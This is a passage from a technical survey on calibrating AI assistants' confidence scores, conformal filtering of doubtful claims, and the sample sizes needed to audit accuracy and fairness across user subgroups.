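The worst subgroup for Platt scaling was people from Europe or the Middle East with few facts in Wikidata. Liu and Wu suggest that such people rarely appear in the models' training data. But obscurity alone doesn't explain the errors. Among people with few facts in Wikidata, the squared error was 0.027 for those who did not play professional sport and 0.003 for those who did. A tester who looked at one trait at a time would have missed that difference.

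These subgroups are all groups of people being written about, so this is third-person fairness, as described in the first section. A student who asks about an obscure Hungarian poet gets unreliable scores whether or not the student is Hungarian. Users could still be affected unequally if some groups ask about obscure people more often, but the study has no data on which users ask about whom.

### Removing doubtful claims

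An assistant can also use claim scores to delete whatever it is unsure of. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to do this with a guarantee that everything left is true with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. Their method adapts conformal prediction, a general technique for turning the output of any model into statements that are right with a known probability. With n graded answers and a permitted failure rate α, it works as follows:

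1. Split each graded answer into claims and give each claim a score.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that removes all of its false claims.
3. Sort these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In every new answer, delete the claims that score below this cutoff.

With 99 graded answers and an allowed failure rate of 10 percent, the method uses the 90th-lowest cutoff. A new answer also has a lowest safe cutoff, which is unknown. If the new request comes from the same source as the graded ones, its cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among theirs. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than the chosen cutoff, so the method removes every false claim at least 90 percent of the time. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the method then removes more true claims along with the false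 ones.

In experiments with GPT-4, the method raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about 30 to 80 percent, and the share of fully correct answers to math problems from 75 to 95 percent. It kept most of the claims in both cases.

The guarantee covers requests on average, so it can fail for a subgroup. Liu and Wu applied this kind of filter to their biographies and found almost no error overall, but subgroups missed the target by up to 10 points on average. The subgroup version of the guarantee requires

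P(all remaining claims are true | g(X) = 1) = 1 − α for every group function g in the collection.

The filter uses different cutoffs for different subgroups and repeats its corrections where subgroups overlap. With one method and a target of 90 percent, the error for people with few facts in Wikidata fell from 5.6 percentage points to 1.7. The gains were smaller than for single-claim scores, and a few subgroups ended up slightly further from the target.

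The filter can also delete too much. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine. To meet a 90 percent guarantee, the filter had to remove nearly all of the answer. Across their medical questions, the original filter kept 24 percent of claims on average at that level, and a better way of scoring claims raised this to 39 percent.

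Their other solution is to weaken the promise when necessary. The system aims to keep at least 70 percent of an answer's claims and then reports how likely the remaining text is to be free of errors. For the shingles answer, it kept almost everything and reported 63 percent. Let p be the reported probability and I a range such as 0.7 to 0.8. The guarantee is

P(all remaining claims are true | p in I, g(X) = 1) = E[p | p in I, g(X) = 1].

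Among a subgroup's filtered answers with reported probabilities between 70 and 80 percent, between 70 and 80 percent are then free of errors. This is very close to multicalibration. One difference is that the guarantee averages over all the graded samples a provider might have drawn, so a provider with an unlucky sample could do worse. Cherian and colleagues suggest defining subgroups by a question's medical area or source, but as Liu and Wu point out, their experiments used only five subgroups, which did not overlap.

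These filters protect users from false claims but not from missing ones. Cherian and colleagues extend the method to other kinds of harm, such as toxic text, but only if deleting a claim can never increase the harm and an empty answer counts as harmless. Incompleteness meets neither condition. In the earlier painkiller example, a filter might keep the correct dose but delete the warning about cold remedies that contain the same drug, leaving the parent with an answer that is true but more dangerous than the original.

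This weakness also affects equality between subgroups. If a model is less accurate on the questions that one group asks, the filter has to delete more from that group's answers to reach the same share of error-free answers. Both groups could then get error-free answers 90 percent of the time, while one gets full explanations and the other gets single sentences or nothing.

### Changing the word probabilities

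Scores and filters work on text that the model has already written. Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024), in *Fair Risk Control*, instead changed the probabilities from which a model picks its next word. They generalized multicalibration from a single number to a list of numbers, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. In simplified notation, their condition is

E[s · g] ≤ α for every g in the collection.

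Here s is the list of errors to be controlled, g picks out a subgroup of prompts and the words of interest, and s · g multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If the lists have only one entry and s is f(X) − Y, the error of a confidence score, this becomes multiaccuracy. If g also picks out a particular score level, it becomes multicalibration.

For text, each entry in s is a word's probability after a given prompt minus its average probability over all prompts. The condition then says that

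|P(x in A) × [P(word in U | x in A) − P(word in U)]| ≤ α

for every subgroup of prompts A and every set of words U. Suppose half of the prompts contain "he" and half "she", and the next word is "doctor" or "lawyer" 50 percent of the time after "he" and 30 percent after "she". The average is 40 percent, so the left side is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 for both subgroups. When this exceeds α, the algorithm slightly lowers the probability of those words after "he" or raises it after "she", makes sure that all the probabilities still add up to 1, and checks again. The researchers prove that it stops after a limited number of steps.

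As in the multiaccuracy formula, the guarantee is weaker for smaller subgroups. With α at 0.002, as in the experiment, a subgroup containing half of the prompts can differ from the average by at most 0.4 percentage points, but one containing 1 percent of them can differ by up to 20 points.

The experiment used BERT, a 2018 model that fills in a missing word in a sentence. The prompts contained male or female words, and the researchers controlled the probabilities of six sets of words, including stereotyped jobs and adjectives. The gaps in these probabilities between male and female prompts stayed within the limit. To check that the model still worked, the researchers used cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts words. It hardly changed (9.9291 before and 9.9285 after), but this is weak evidence because both scores are poor. Guessing at random among the roughly 30,000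 entries in the standard English BERT vocabulary would score about 10.3 in the usual units.

The experiment did not test full answers, correctness or differences between users. The word "she" in a prompt usually refers to someone the text describes rather than the user. The condition also makes probabilities similar without comparing them to a right answer, and making them similar would be a mistake where sex or pregnancy is relevant to medical advice. In principle, s could list the errors of whole answers instead of words, but with a vocabulary of 30,000 there are more than 10⁴⁴⁷ possible 100-word answers, too many to list. Controlling one word at a time doesn't solve this, because small differences can add up over a long answer, as in the earlier attempt to match next tokens across identities.

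### Confidence in different languages

The closest evidence about users comes from work on languages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, compared the calibration of eight families of models in English and other languages. Their measure is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy. These are the results for five of the models on a version of MMLU in 15 languages:

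| Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

LLaMA3's confidence is fairly reliable in English but misleading in most other languages. Qwen3's is similarly reliable in English and other languages, which the researchers link to its training on 119 languages. Aya, a multilingual model, is overconfident in every language. Olmo3 has only a small gap between languages, but it is badly calibrated in all of them. All of these models are small, but the gap is not limited to multiple-choice questions. When LLaMA3 wrote its own answers to factual questions, its calibration error, averaged over four ways of measuring confidence, was 17.6 points in English and 35.4 in other languages.

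Temperature scaling makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. Using a single such correction for all languages slightly increased LLaMA3's average error, from 22.4 to 23.4 points. Zhou and colleagues then fitted a separate correction for each language. They also took the confidence from earlier stages of the model's processing, because its final stage seems to be specialized for English. Together, these changes reduced the error to 3.1 points.

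This correction applies to a subgroup that an assistant can recognize from the request alone. Language is also easier to handle than most traits because a request is usually in one language, so each language can have its own correction. Adding education or age would create overlapping subgroups and require something like multicalibration. Each language also needs its own graded sample. The result was measured on two test sets and does not guarantee the same for every language.

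Good calibration doesn't mean good answers. LLaMA3 was better calibrated in Yoruba than in French, with calibration errors of 8.2 and 13.9 points. But its low confidence in Yoruba was justified, since it answered only 27 percent of the questions correctly, barely more than the 25 percent expected from guessing. In French, it answered 51 percent correctly.

### What an assistant can do with a corrected score

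An assistant with reliable confidence scores can warn the user about a doubtful answer, withhold it, or pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Fedorova and colleagues, for example, propose adding a warning to answers that are probably false and withholding those that are probably unsafe. How much a badly served group benefits depends on which of these options the provider chooses.

In the previous section's example, the assistant answers 95 percent of group A's requests correctly and 75 percent of group B's. Suppose more detailed, accurate scores now divide group B's answers into two halves, scored 0.95 and 0.55, while all of group A's answers score 0.95. The provider acts on every answer scored below 0.8.

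If the assistant adds a warning, group B gets the same answers as before, and people with no other source of advice gain little.

If the assistant abstains, half of group B's requests would go unanswered, including many that it would have got right, and the share that get a correct answer would fall from 75 percent to 47.5 percent. A provider could still present this as equal quality, because every answer the assistant gives has a 95 percent chance of being right, whichever group the user belongs to. Abstaining may be wise for medical questions, where a wrong answer can be worse than none, but it is a poor choice when someone wants help drafting a letter.

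Only handing over the doubtful requests can raise the number of correct answers. If a stronger model gets 90 percent of them right, group B's total rises to 47.5 + 45 = 92.5 percent, almost as high as group A's. The score identifies the doubtful requests, but the improvement depends on the stronger model being good at the requests the first one gets wrong. For users who write in Ekpeye, or another language that even the best models barely handle, the assistant would have to hand the request to a person who speaks it.

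## How many examples does it take to check quality in every subgroup?

If an assistant is right about 90 percent of the time, a few hundred graded answers are enough to measure its accuracy in one subgroup to within 3 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gap between two subgroups takes about 700 answers from each, or twice as many if the tester makes dozens of comparisons. Finding enough people in a subgroup is often harder. If a subgroup makes up 1 percent of users, a random sample has to include tens of thousands of users to contain a few hundred of its members. Learning corrected confidence scores takes additional data.

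### Measuring one subgroup

The confidence interval from the first section can be turned around to give a sample size. If the accuracy in a subgroup is a, and the tester wants the 95 percent interval to extend w either side of it, the number of answers needed is

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a)/w².

With a = 0.9 and w = 0.03, this gives 3.84 × 0.09/0.0009, or about 384 answers. Because w is squared, halving it quadruples the number of answers needed. An interval of ±5 points takes about 140 answers, and one of ±1 point takes about 3,460.

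All these answers have to come from the subgroup. If 1 percent of users belong to it and each user gives one answer, a random sample of 38,400 users contains 384 members on average. About half of such samples would contain fewer, so a tester would need almost 42,000 users to have a 95 percent chance of reaching 384.

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes how averages behave in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula fails if every answer is right, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays wide when there is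 little data. For six right answers out of six, it runs from 61 to 100 percent.

Collecting more data can be costly when only experts can judge the answers. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 legal documents that cost an estimated $2 million to label.

### Detecting a gap between groups

Suppose an assistant is right 90 percent of the time for one group and 85 percent for another. A tester who compares them can make two mistakes: reporting a gap that is only chance, or missing a real one. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of the first and ask for 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of the stated size. The number of answers needed from each group is then

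n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.15)/0.05² ≈ 680.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Detecting a gap half as large, 2.5 points, takes about 2,500 answers from each group. Detecting a 5-point gap between one group and a fixed standard of 90 percent takes only about 320, because only the group's figure is uncertain.

Even a very large test can't detect every gap. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents free software for such calculations and uses it to reanalyze published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. A more sensitive test might have confirmed some of them, but it would have required knowing which questions each model got right.

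The correction is needed because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If a tester makes 32 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³², or 81 percent. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent by 32. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.16 and the number of graded answers per group from 680 to about 1,400, for a total of about 45,000 across 32 subgroups.

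Comparing every pair of the 32 subgroups takes 496 comparisons, but the number of answers needed per group only rises to about 1,950. The size of the smallest subgroup usually matters much more than the number of subgroups.

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a toolbox for medical imaging models that limits the number of comparisons. It ignores subgroups below a minimum size and compares each of the others only with people who differ on every trait that defines it. For example, it compares women under 25 with people who are neither women nor under 25. This can miss the kind of gap an intersectional test is meant to find. In the four-cell example from the first section, native speakers without a degree and non-native speakers with a degree both got acceptable responses 70 percent of the time. The toolbox would compare these two groups and find no gap. Comparing native speakers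 without a degree with everyone else would show a gap of 13 points.

Testers who simulate users need fewer questions if they send the same ones for both groups. Miller recommends comparing the scores question by question, because a hard question tends to be hard in both conditions and much of the noise cancels out. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting the gap between 85 and 90 percent takes about 350 questions instead of 680. Asking each question several times also helps, but only up to a point, because the result still depends on which questions are in the test. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, and unlimited answers reduce it by only two-thirds. Comparing question by question doesn't work for real users' own requests, because different people ask different things.

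### Many answers from few users

The figures so far assume that every answer is independent. In practice, answers to the same person tend to be similar in quality, because that person writes in one style and often returns to the same topics. Let ρ be the correlation between the quality scores of two answers to the same user. If every user contributes m answers, Miller's formula for data that comes in clusters simplifies to the ordinary variance multiplied by

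1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose 50 users contribute 20 answers each and ρ is 0.1. The factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 345 independent ones. At an accuracy of 90 percent, the interval is ±3.2 points instead of the ±1.9 that the ordinary formula gives. Even a correlation of 0.1 here means that the accuracy for an individual user typically differs from the average by more than 9 points.

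Collecting more answers from the same people soon adds little information. With ρ at 0.1, 50 users can never provide more information than 50/0.1 = 500 independent answers, however many requests each sends. Adding users helps far more: 345 people who give one answer each provide as much information as the 1,000 answers from 50 people.

When several examples come from the same person, treating them as independent can change a conclusion about intersectional effects. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalyzed a test of five companies' speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender. When they first averaged each speaker's recordings, the separate effects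 of race and gender were still clear, but the evidence for an interaction disappeared. There may still be an interaction, but 105 speakers were too few to establish it.

The problem is most serious when one or two biographies represent a whole group. In one experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, one man's biography and one woman's represented less educated Iranians, and the models answered 1,000 science questions for each. If ρ is 0.1, those 2,000 answers provide as much evidence about less educated Iranians in general as 2,000/(1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 20, independent answers. A ρ of about that size is plausible because accuracy in the study sometimes differed by 10 to 20 points between biographies of the same kind of person, but two biographies are too few to estimate it reliably. The researchers ran the experiment four times, which averages out randomness in the models' answers but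 doesn't increase the number of biographies.

The 2,000 answers are still good evidence of how a model treats those two biographies. Spreading the questions over many biographies would give better evidence about the group. With 200 biographies and five questions each, the factor is only 1.4, so 1,000 answers give as much information as about 710 independent ones.

This only works if the biographies vary as much as the people they represent. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites research in which simulated survey respondents' answers varied less within a demographic group than real people's did. If model-written biographies are similarly uniform, adding more of them would narrow the interval without making the result much more representative.

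### The price of a guarantee for every subgroup

An audit of overall quality can pass even though a subgroup gets much worse service. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, works out when this happens. Let τ be the highest failure rate that the audit allows. Suppose a subgroup with share s of all users has a failure rate p₁ above τ, while everyone else has a rate p₀ below it. The overall rate is (1 − s)p₀ + s × p₁, which stays below the limit whenever

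s < (τ − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀).

In the paper's example, the limit is 5 percent, the subgroup's failure rate is 15 percent, and everyone else's is 2 percent. The formula gives 0.03/0.13, or 23 percent. Almost a quarter of users could therefore experience three times the permitted failure rate without pushing the overall rate above the limit. To pass, the audit has to show with 97.5 percent confidence that the overall rate is below 5 percent, which allows at most 11 failures in 400 cases. These are the results:

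| Subgroup's share of users | Overall failure rate | Chance of passing with 400 cases | Chance of passing with 1,600 cases | Total cases needed to check the subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 85% | 100% | 31,200 |
| 5% | 2.7% | 63% | 99.8% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 33% | 91% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.6% | 4% | 9% | 1,560 |

A larger audit is more likely to pass, because the overall rate is below the limit and more data makes this clearer. Enlarging an overall audit therefore does not protect a small subgroup.

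The last column shows the total number of cases needed for a guarantee about the subgroup itself. If the subgroup's true failure rate is 2 percent, the auditor needs 312 cases from it to have an 80 percent chance of proving that the rate is below 5 percent. A random sample of n cases contains n × s from the subgroup on average, so the total has to be 312/s, which doubles each time the share halves. If the guarantee covers many subgroups, the smallest one determines the total, and correcting for the number of claims raises the 312 somewhat.

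deVadoss concludes that an ordinary overall audit provides no evidence at all about a small subgroup. This is right if the question is whether the subgroup is well served. A subgroup with 10 percent of users contributes about 40 of 400 cases, and even 40 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 9 percent. But ten failures among those 40 would be a clear warning, so the auditor should still look. The failure rates in the example are invented and the paper doesn't test any real system, but the cost follows from random sampling and would be the same for any assistant. The Heron promise described earlier requires 1,000 questions from each of eight combinations of traits. If the rarest combination made up 1 percent of users, a random sample would need about 100,000 people.

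One way to reduce the number of examples needed is to demand less for small groups. Kearns and colleagues multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, as the multiaccuracy formula does, because small groups are hard to measure. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people a fairness test is often meant to protect. With a tolerance of 0.01, any group with less than 1 percent of the population passes, however large its gap. The rule also discourages data collection. Suppose accuracy is 85 percent overall and 15 percent for one group. If the group makes up 1 percent of the data, the weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007 and the model passes. If the provider collects more data from the group and its share rises to 20 percent, the weighted gap is 0.14 and the same model fails.

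Himmelreich and colleagues would instead keep one minimum standard for everyone and decide who bears the burden of proof. Under what they call the optimist's model, a system passes unless the data show that some subgroup falls below the standard. Under the pessimist's model, a system passes only if the data show that every subgroup is above the standard. Suppose the standard is 85 percent and an assistant got 20 of 25 answers right for a subgroup. The interval they use runs from 67 to 93 percent, which includes the standard, so the assistant passes the optimist's test and fails the pessimist's. With 1,000 answers at the same 80 percent accuracy, the interval is 78 to 82 percent, which is entirely below the standard, so the assistant fails both.

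The optimist's test therefore rewards a provider for testing as little as possible. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but in their experiments on existing datasets, scores on the optimist's measure generally rose as they added data. However, they also trained the models on the added data, which could improve the models themselves, whereas grading more answers from a finished assistant doesn't make it better. A provider that wants to guarantee quality needs the pessimist's test, which is also the kind Heron has to pass. For very small groups, the test needs a better interval than the one Himmelreich and colleagues use, because six right answers out of six give a standard error of zero, so the subgroup would pass any standard.

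### Sampling more people from small groups

The most direct remedy is stratified sampling, in which the tester draws a chosen number of people from each subgroup. Grading 384 answers from each of Heron's eight combinations takes 3,072 in total, however rare some combinations are. To calculate overall accuracy, the tester then weights each combination by its real share of users. This figure is usually less precise than one from a random sample of the same size, because small groups are overrepresented in the stratified sample.

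Stratified sampling can reduce the number of answers an auditor has to grade. In the example with a 1 percent subgroup, a random sample needs 31,200 cases to include 312 from the subgroup. If a short survey can identify the subgroup's members first, the auditor has to grade only those 312 cases. Someone still has to survey about 31,200 users, but asking a user a few questions costs much less than having a doctor grade an answer.

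This approach assumes that the tester can learn people's traits before choosing whose answers to grade, which is often difficult on a deployed assistant. It also assumes that the chosen people are a random sample of their subgroup. If only the most enthusiastic users answer the survey, 384 of them will give a precise estimate for enthusiastic users, not for the whole subgroup. Finally, the subgroup must have enough people. A service with 10,000 users has only about 100 in a 1 percent subgroup, so the tester would have to collect several answers from each, with the loss of information described above.

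### Borrowing from related groups

When more data isn't available, a tester can use results from similar groups to improve the estimate for a small one. Herlihy and colleagues demonstrate this with hospital records of people with diabetes. Their sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age group and race or ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients. Testers often leave such groups out or merge them into a category like "other", which can hide the problems they are looking for.

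The researchers evaluated a simple model that predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their method, structured regression, estimates the model's performance for all 32 groups at once. It uses each trait separately, each full combination of traits, and other facts such as the number of earlier hospital visits. A penalty keeps the effect of each of these small unless the data strongly support a larger one. With no penalty, each group's estimate is its own average, while a very large penalty gives every group the same estimate. The researchers choose a penalty in between by repeatedly hiding part of the data and checking which penalty gives the best predictions for the hidden part.

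Empirical Bayes, a simpler method that they also tested, makes the principle easier to see. It sets

estimate = overall average + w × (subgroup average − overall average), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

Here τ is the typical true difference between a subgroup and the overall average (no longer the failure limit), and σ²/n is the sampling variance of the subgroup's average. As n grows, w rises from near 0 to near 1, and the estimate moves from the overall average toward the subgroup's own average.

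Suppose an assistant's overall accuracy is 90 percent, τ is 5 points, σ² is 0.09, and the true accuracy in one subgroup is only 70 percent. The method would give these estimates on average:

| Graded answers from the subgroup | Weight w | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.14 | 87% |
| 25 | 0.41 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.74 | 75% |
| 400 | 0.92 | 72% |

With six answers, the method hides 17 of the 20 points. It is still sensible for most small groups, because a very low score on six answers is usually due to chance. Herlihy and colleagues could test this because they drew their sample from 73,988 hospital admissions, so they knew the correct values. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and a third borrowing method were all much more accurate than separate averages, especially for groups of 25 patients or fewer.

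The gain in certainty was much smaller. Structured regression made the confidence intervals at most 20 percent narrower on average. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.6 times as much data (1/0.8²) to narrow them by 20 percent, so the six Hispanic women would provide as much certainty as nine or ten. Borrowing can improve a tester's estimate for a small group, but it can't replace the data that a guarantee requires.

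Borrowing also assumes that results for related groups, such as older women and Hispanic patients, are a reasonable guide to results for older Hispanic women. That assumption fails when the harm comes from the combination of traits. In the experiment with matched biographies, Claude's science accuracy for the less educated Iranian user was 23 points lower than expected from the separate effects of education and nationality. With only a handful of answers for that user, a method that borrows would have given an estimate near the expected value and missed most of the harm. In the four-cell example, every single-trait average is 80 percent, so borrowing would pull all four estimates towards 80 percent.

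A tester can check for such effects by comparing a regression that uses only separate traits with one that also includes their combinations. This takes more data than finding a gap between two groups. Suppose accuracy is 90 percent in three of four cells and 85 percent in the fourth. Detecting the interaction with 80 percent power takes about 1,250 answers from each cell, or 5,000 in total. Detecting a 5-point gap between two groups takes about 1,400 in total. If one cell has only six answers, the test has almost no chance of detecting an interaction there, however much data the other cells have. A negative result is then no evidence that borrowing was safe. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups in how often the hospital model missed patients who did return, and concluded that the sample was too small to tell.

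### Active auditing

Active auditing aims to reduce the number of queries by using earlier answers to choose each new one. Suppose a bank's model approves every applicant above some unknown income. An auditor with a list of 1,000 applicants, sorted by income, can ask about the one in the middle, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. The auditor will find the cutoff in about ten queries. The auditor then knows the decision for every applicant on the list and can calculate the approval rate for any group exactly. Estimating the rates to within 3 percentage points from random samples could take about 1,000 queries per group.

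*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) extends this idea to several groups and more complicated models. Each query contains one person from each group, and the auditor sees only how the model's decisions for them differ. The algorithm looks for queries on which the remaining possible explanations of the model's behavior disagree. With random sampling, the number of queries grows with k/ε², where k is the number of groups and ε is the error allowed. With the new method, the upper limit on the number of queries grows with 1/ε times a measure of how complex the model could be, so halving the allowed error roughly doubles the limit instead of quadrupling it.

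The researchers tested the method on datasets about criminal defendants, credit applicants and students, using simple classifiers. After 1,000 queries, it generally estimated the largest gap in approval rates more accurately than random sampling did. But each query requires one decision from the model for every group, so 1,000 queries about four groups require 4,000 decisions. With ten yes/no traits, each query would have to include 1,024 people, one for each combination of traits.

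This method seems hard to apply to an assistant. It needs fewer examples because the auditor knows what kind of rule the model follows, so a few answers rule out most of the possible rules. Nobody has a comparably simple description of when an assistant is right. The method also measures approval rates, which an auditor can read directly from the model's decisions, whereas a grader has to judge every answer from an assistant. Like stratified sampling, it needs a pool of cases whose groups are already known.

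A more modest form of adaptive testing would suit assistants better. The tester grades a small sample from every subgroup, then collects fresh answers from the subgroups that scored worst. The answers have to be fresh because bad luck partly explains the lowest scores in the first round. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which subgroups to test for significant gaps after looking at their results. This two-step approach can find subgroups that get poor answers without much grading, but it can't guarantee that the others get good ones. If an assistant's true accuracy for a subgroup is 85 percent, it has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least 90 of the first 100 answers right.

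## How many examples does it take to learn multicalibrated scores?

In the worst case, the number of graded examples needed to learn multicalibrated scores grows like 1/ε³ as the allowed error ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. At ε = 0.01, these terms are 1,000,000 and 10,000. Halving the error multiplies the first by eight and the second by four. The terms leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so a provider can't use them alone to work out how many answers to grade. Collections of groups built from a few traits avoid the higher rate, and real data often requires fewer examples than the worst case.

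### Learning and checking

To check existing scores, a tester compares the average score with the share of correct responses at each score level in each subgroup. If the subgroups and levels are fixed, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² examples. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports that its estimates improved at the expected rate on simulated data. Learning is a different task because the provider has to find scores that will be right in every subgroup for future requests.

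The measure of error used here comes from *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026). In the notation of the earlier section on multicalibration, it is

max over g of Σ |E[g(X) × 1{f(X) = v} × (f(X) − Y)]|,

where the sum runs over all scores v, and 1{f(X) = v} is 1 for cases with score v and 0 for others. Suppose a subgroup makes up 20 percent of cases. Half of its responses have a score of 0.9, but only 80 percent of these are correct. The other half have a score of 0.6, and 70 percent are correct. Each half contains 10 percent of all cases and its scores are off by 0.10, so the subgroup's error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The absolute values prevent the two mistakes from canceling out.

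They also make chance variation look like error. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated tasks with known probabilities and found that even the true probabilities had a positive measured multicalibration error. Suppose a subgroup has ten score levels with 100 responses each, and about 80 percent are correct at every level. Scores that matched the true probabilities would still appear off by about 3 percentage points on average.

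This noise grows with the number of score levels. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, about 1/ε³ examples are enough to check scores that take about 1/ε different values, if the collection of subgroups isn't too complex. The rate for learning such scores is the same, so checking clearly needs fewer examples only when there are few levels. Checking can also take more computation than learning. For some collections, a fast algorithm can learn good scores, but under a standard assumption no fast algorithm can reliably approximate the error of scores that someone else supplies.

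### The rate for multicalibration

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, from April 2026, shows that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about ε⁻³ examples are enough to reach an error of ε with a probability of at least two-thirds, and that no method can do so in every case with substantially fewer. Its theorem allows the number of subgroups to grow as ε shrinks, up to any fixed power of 1/ε. With a power of 2, for instance, there could be 10,000 subgroups at ε = 0.01.

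The third power comes, roughly, from multiplying the number of score levels by the number of examples each level needs. Rounding scores to levels of width ε produces about 1/ε levels, or 100 at ε = 0.01. Estimating the accuracy at one level to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, or 10,000. All the levels together therefore need about 1/ε³ examples, or 1,000,000. Ordinary calibration needs fewer because a provider can give every response the same score, the assistant's overall accuracy, and estimate only that average. A single score usually fails for multicalibration because accuracy differs between subgroups.

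Researchers took almost a decade to find a method that needs this few examples. The original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs about 1/(α^5.5 × γ^1.5) examples, where α is the error allowed within each subgroup and γ is the smallest subgroup's share of cases. The April paper converts this to its own measure by setting both α and γ to ε, which gives ε⁻⁷.

A 2022 method by Gupta and colleagues needs about ε⁻⁴ examples, which it processes one at a time. It keeps the error at every score level below the same limit. Since the errors at 1/ε levels can add up, that limit has to be about ε², and estimating an average to within ε² takes about ε⁻⁴ examples. A 2025 method by Noarov and colleagues has a tighter limit for levels that contain fewer cases. With K levels, the total error then grows with √K instead of K, which lowers the rate to ε⁻³.

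Progress was less steady than it looks from these three numbers. Two other methods from 2022 and 2023 have rates of ε⁻⁸ and ε⁻¹⁰ after conversion, but they were designed for different measures of error. The second method's rate is ε⁻⁵ under its own measure, and the conversion doubles the exponent.

The method behind the April result gives randomized scores, so the same response could get 0.8 one day and 0.6 the next. This randomness can hide mistakes. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) give an example with two equally common cases, one always wrong and one always right. A system scores the first case 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but if the system always gives each case the same one of these scores, the calibration error is at least 1/6. They nevertheless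 found a different way to learn fixed scores at the ε⁻³ rate, whereas the best earlier method for fixed scores needed about ε⁻⁶ examples.

### Why no method can do better

The proof of the lower bound constructs cases that are hard for every learning method. Put in terms of an assistant, it goes like this:

1. Imagine m equally common types of request, sorted from hard to easy, where m is roughly 1/ε. Accuracy climbs from one type to the next like a staircase. The odd-numbered steps have known heights. Each even-numbered step is either level with the one before it or slightly higher, by an amount proportional to 1/m, and the learner doesn't know which. Each possible staircase differs from every other in at least an eighth of these hidden choices.
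2. Add a small collection of subgroups, about log⁴(1/ε) of them. Weighted combinations of these subgroups can closely imitate any rule of the form "all types up to number r". Since accuracy only rises, any given score is too high for the types up to some point and too low for the rest. The subgroups reveal both mistakes, which would otherwise cancel out. Scores with a small multicalibration error must therefore be close to the true accuracy for most types.
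3. Scores this accurate reveal the whole staircase, because only one possible staircase is close enough to match them.
4. The number of possible staircases grows exponentially with m, so picking out the right one takes an amount of information proportional to m. Each graded response provides very little, at most about 1/m², because the possible accuracies differ by only about 1/m. The learner therefore needs about m × m² = m³ examples, or roughly ε⁻³.

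The omitted logarithmic factors matter at realistic error levels. The full lower bound is proportional to 1/(ε³ log³(1/ε)). At ε = 0.01, log³(1/ε) is about 98, and dividing by it reduces the million to about 10,000, the same as the term for ordinary calibration. With the constants used in the proof, the hard cases exist only when ε is below about 0.000004. A more careful proof might extend them to larger errors, but the theorem doesn't show that multicalibration requires more examples than ordinary calibration at an error of 1 percent.

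### Few subgroups and very many

The lower bound applies to collections that grow as ε shrinks, even if they grow slowly. A simpler method works for a fixed collection of |G| subgroups. It sorts the cases into at most 2^|G| cells according to which subgroups they belong to, and uses each cell's observed accuracy as the score for every response in it. Each subgroup consists of whole cells, so the scores are calibrated in every subgroup. This takes about 2^|G|/ε² examples, so the rate is again ε⁻² when the number of subgroups is fixed.

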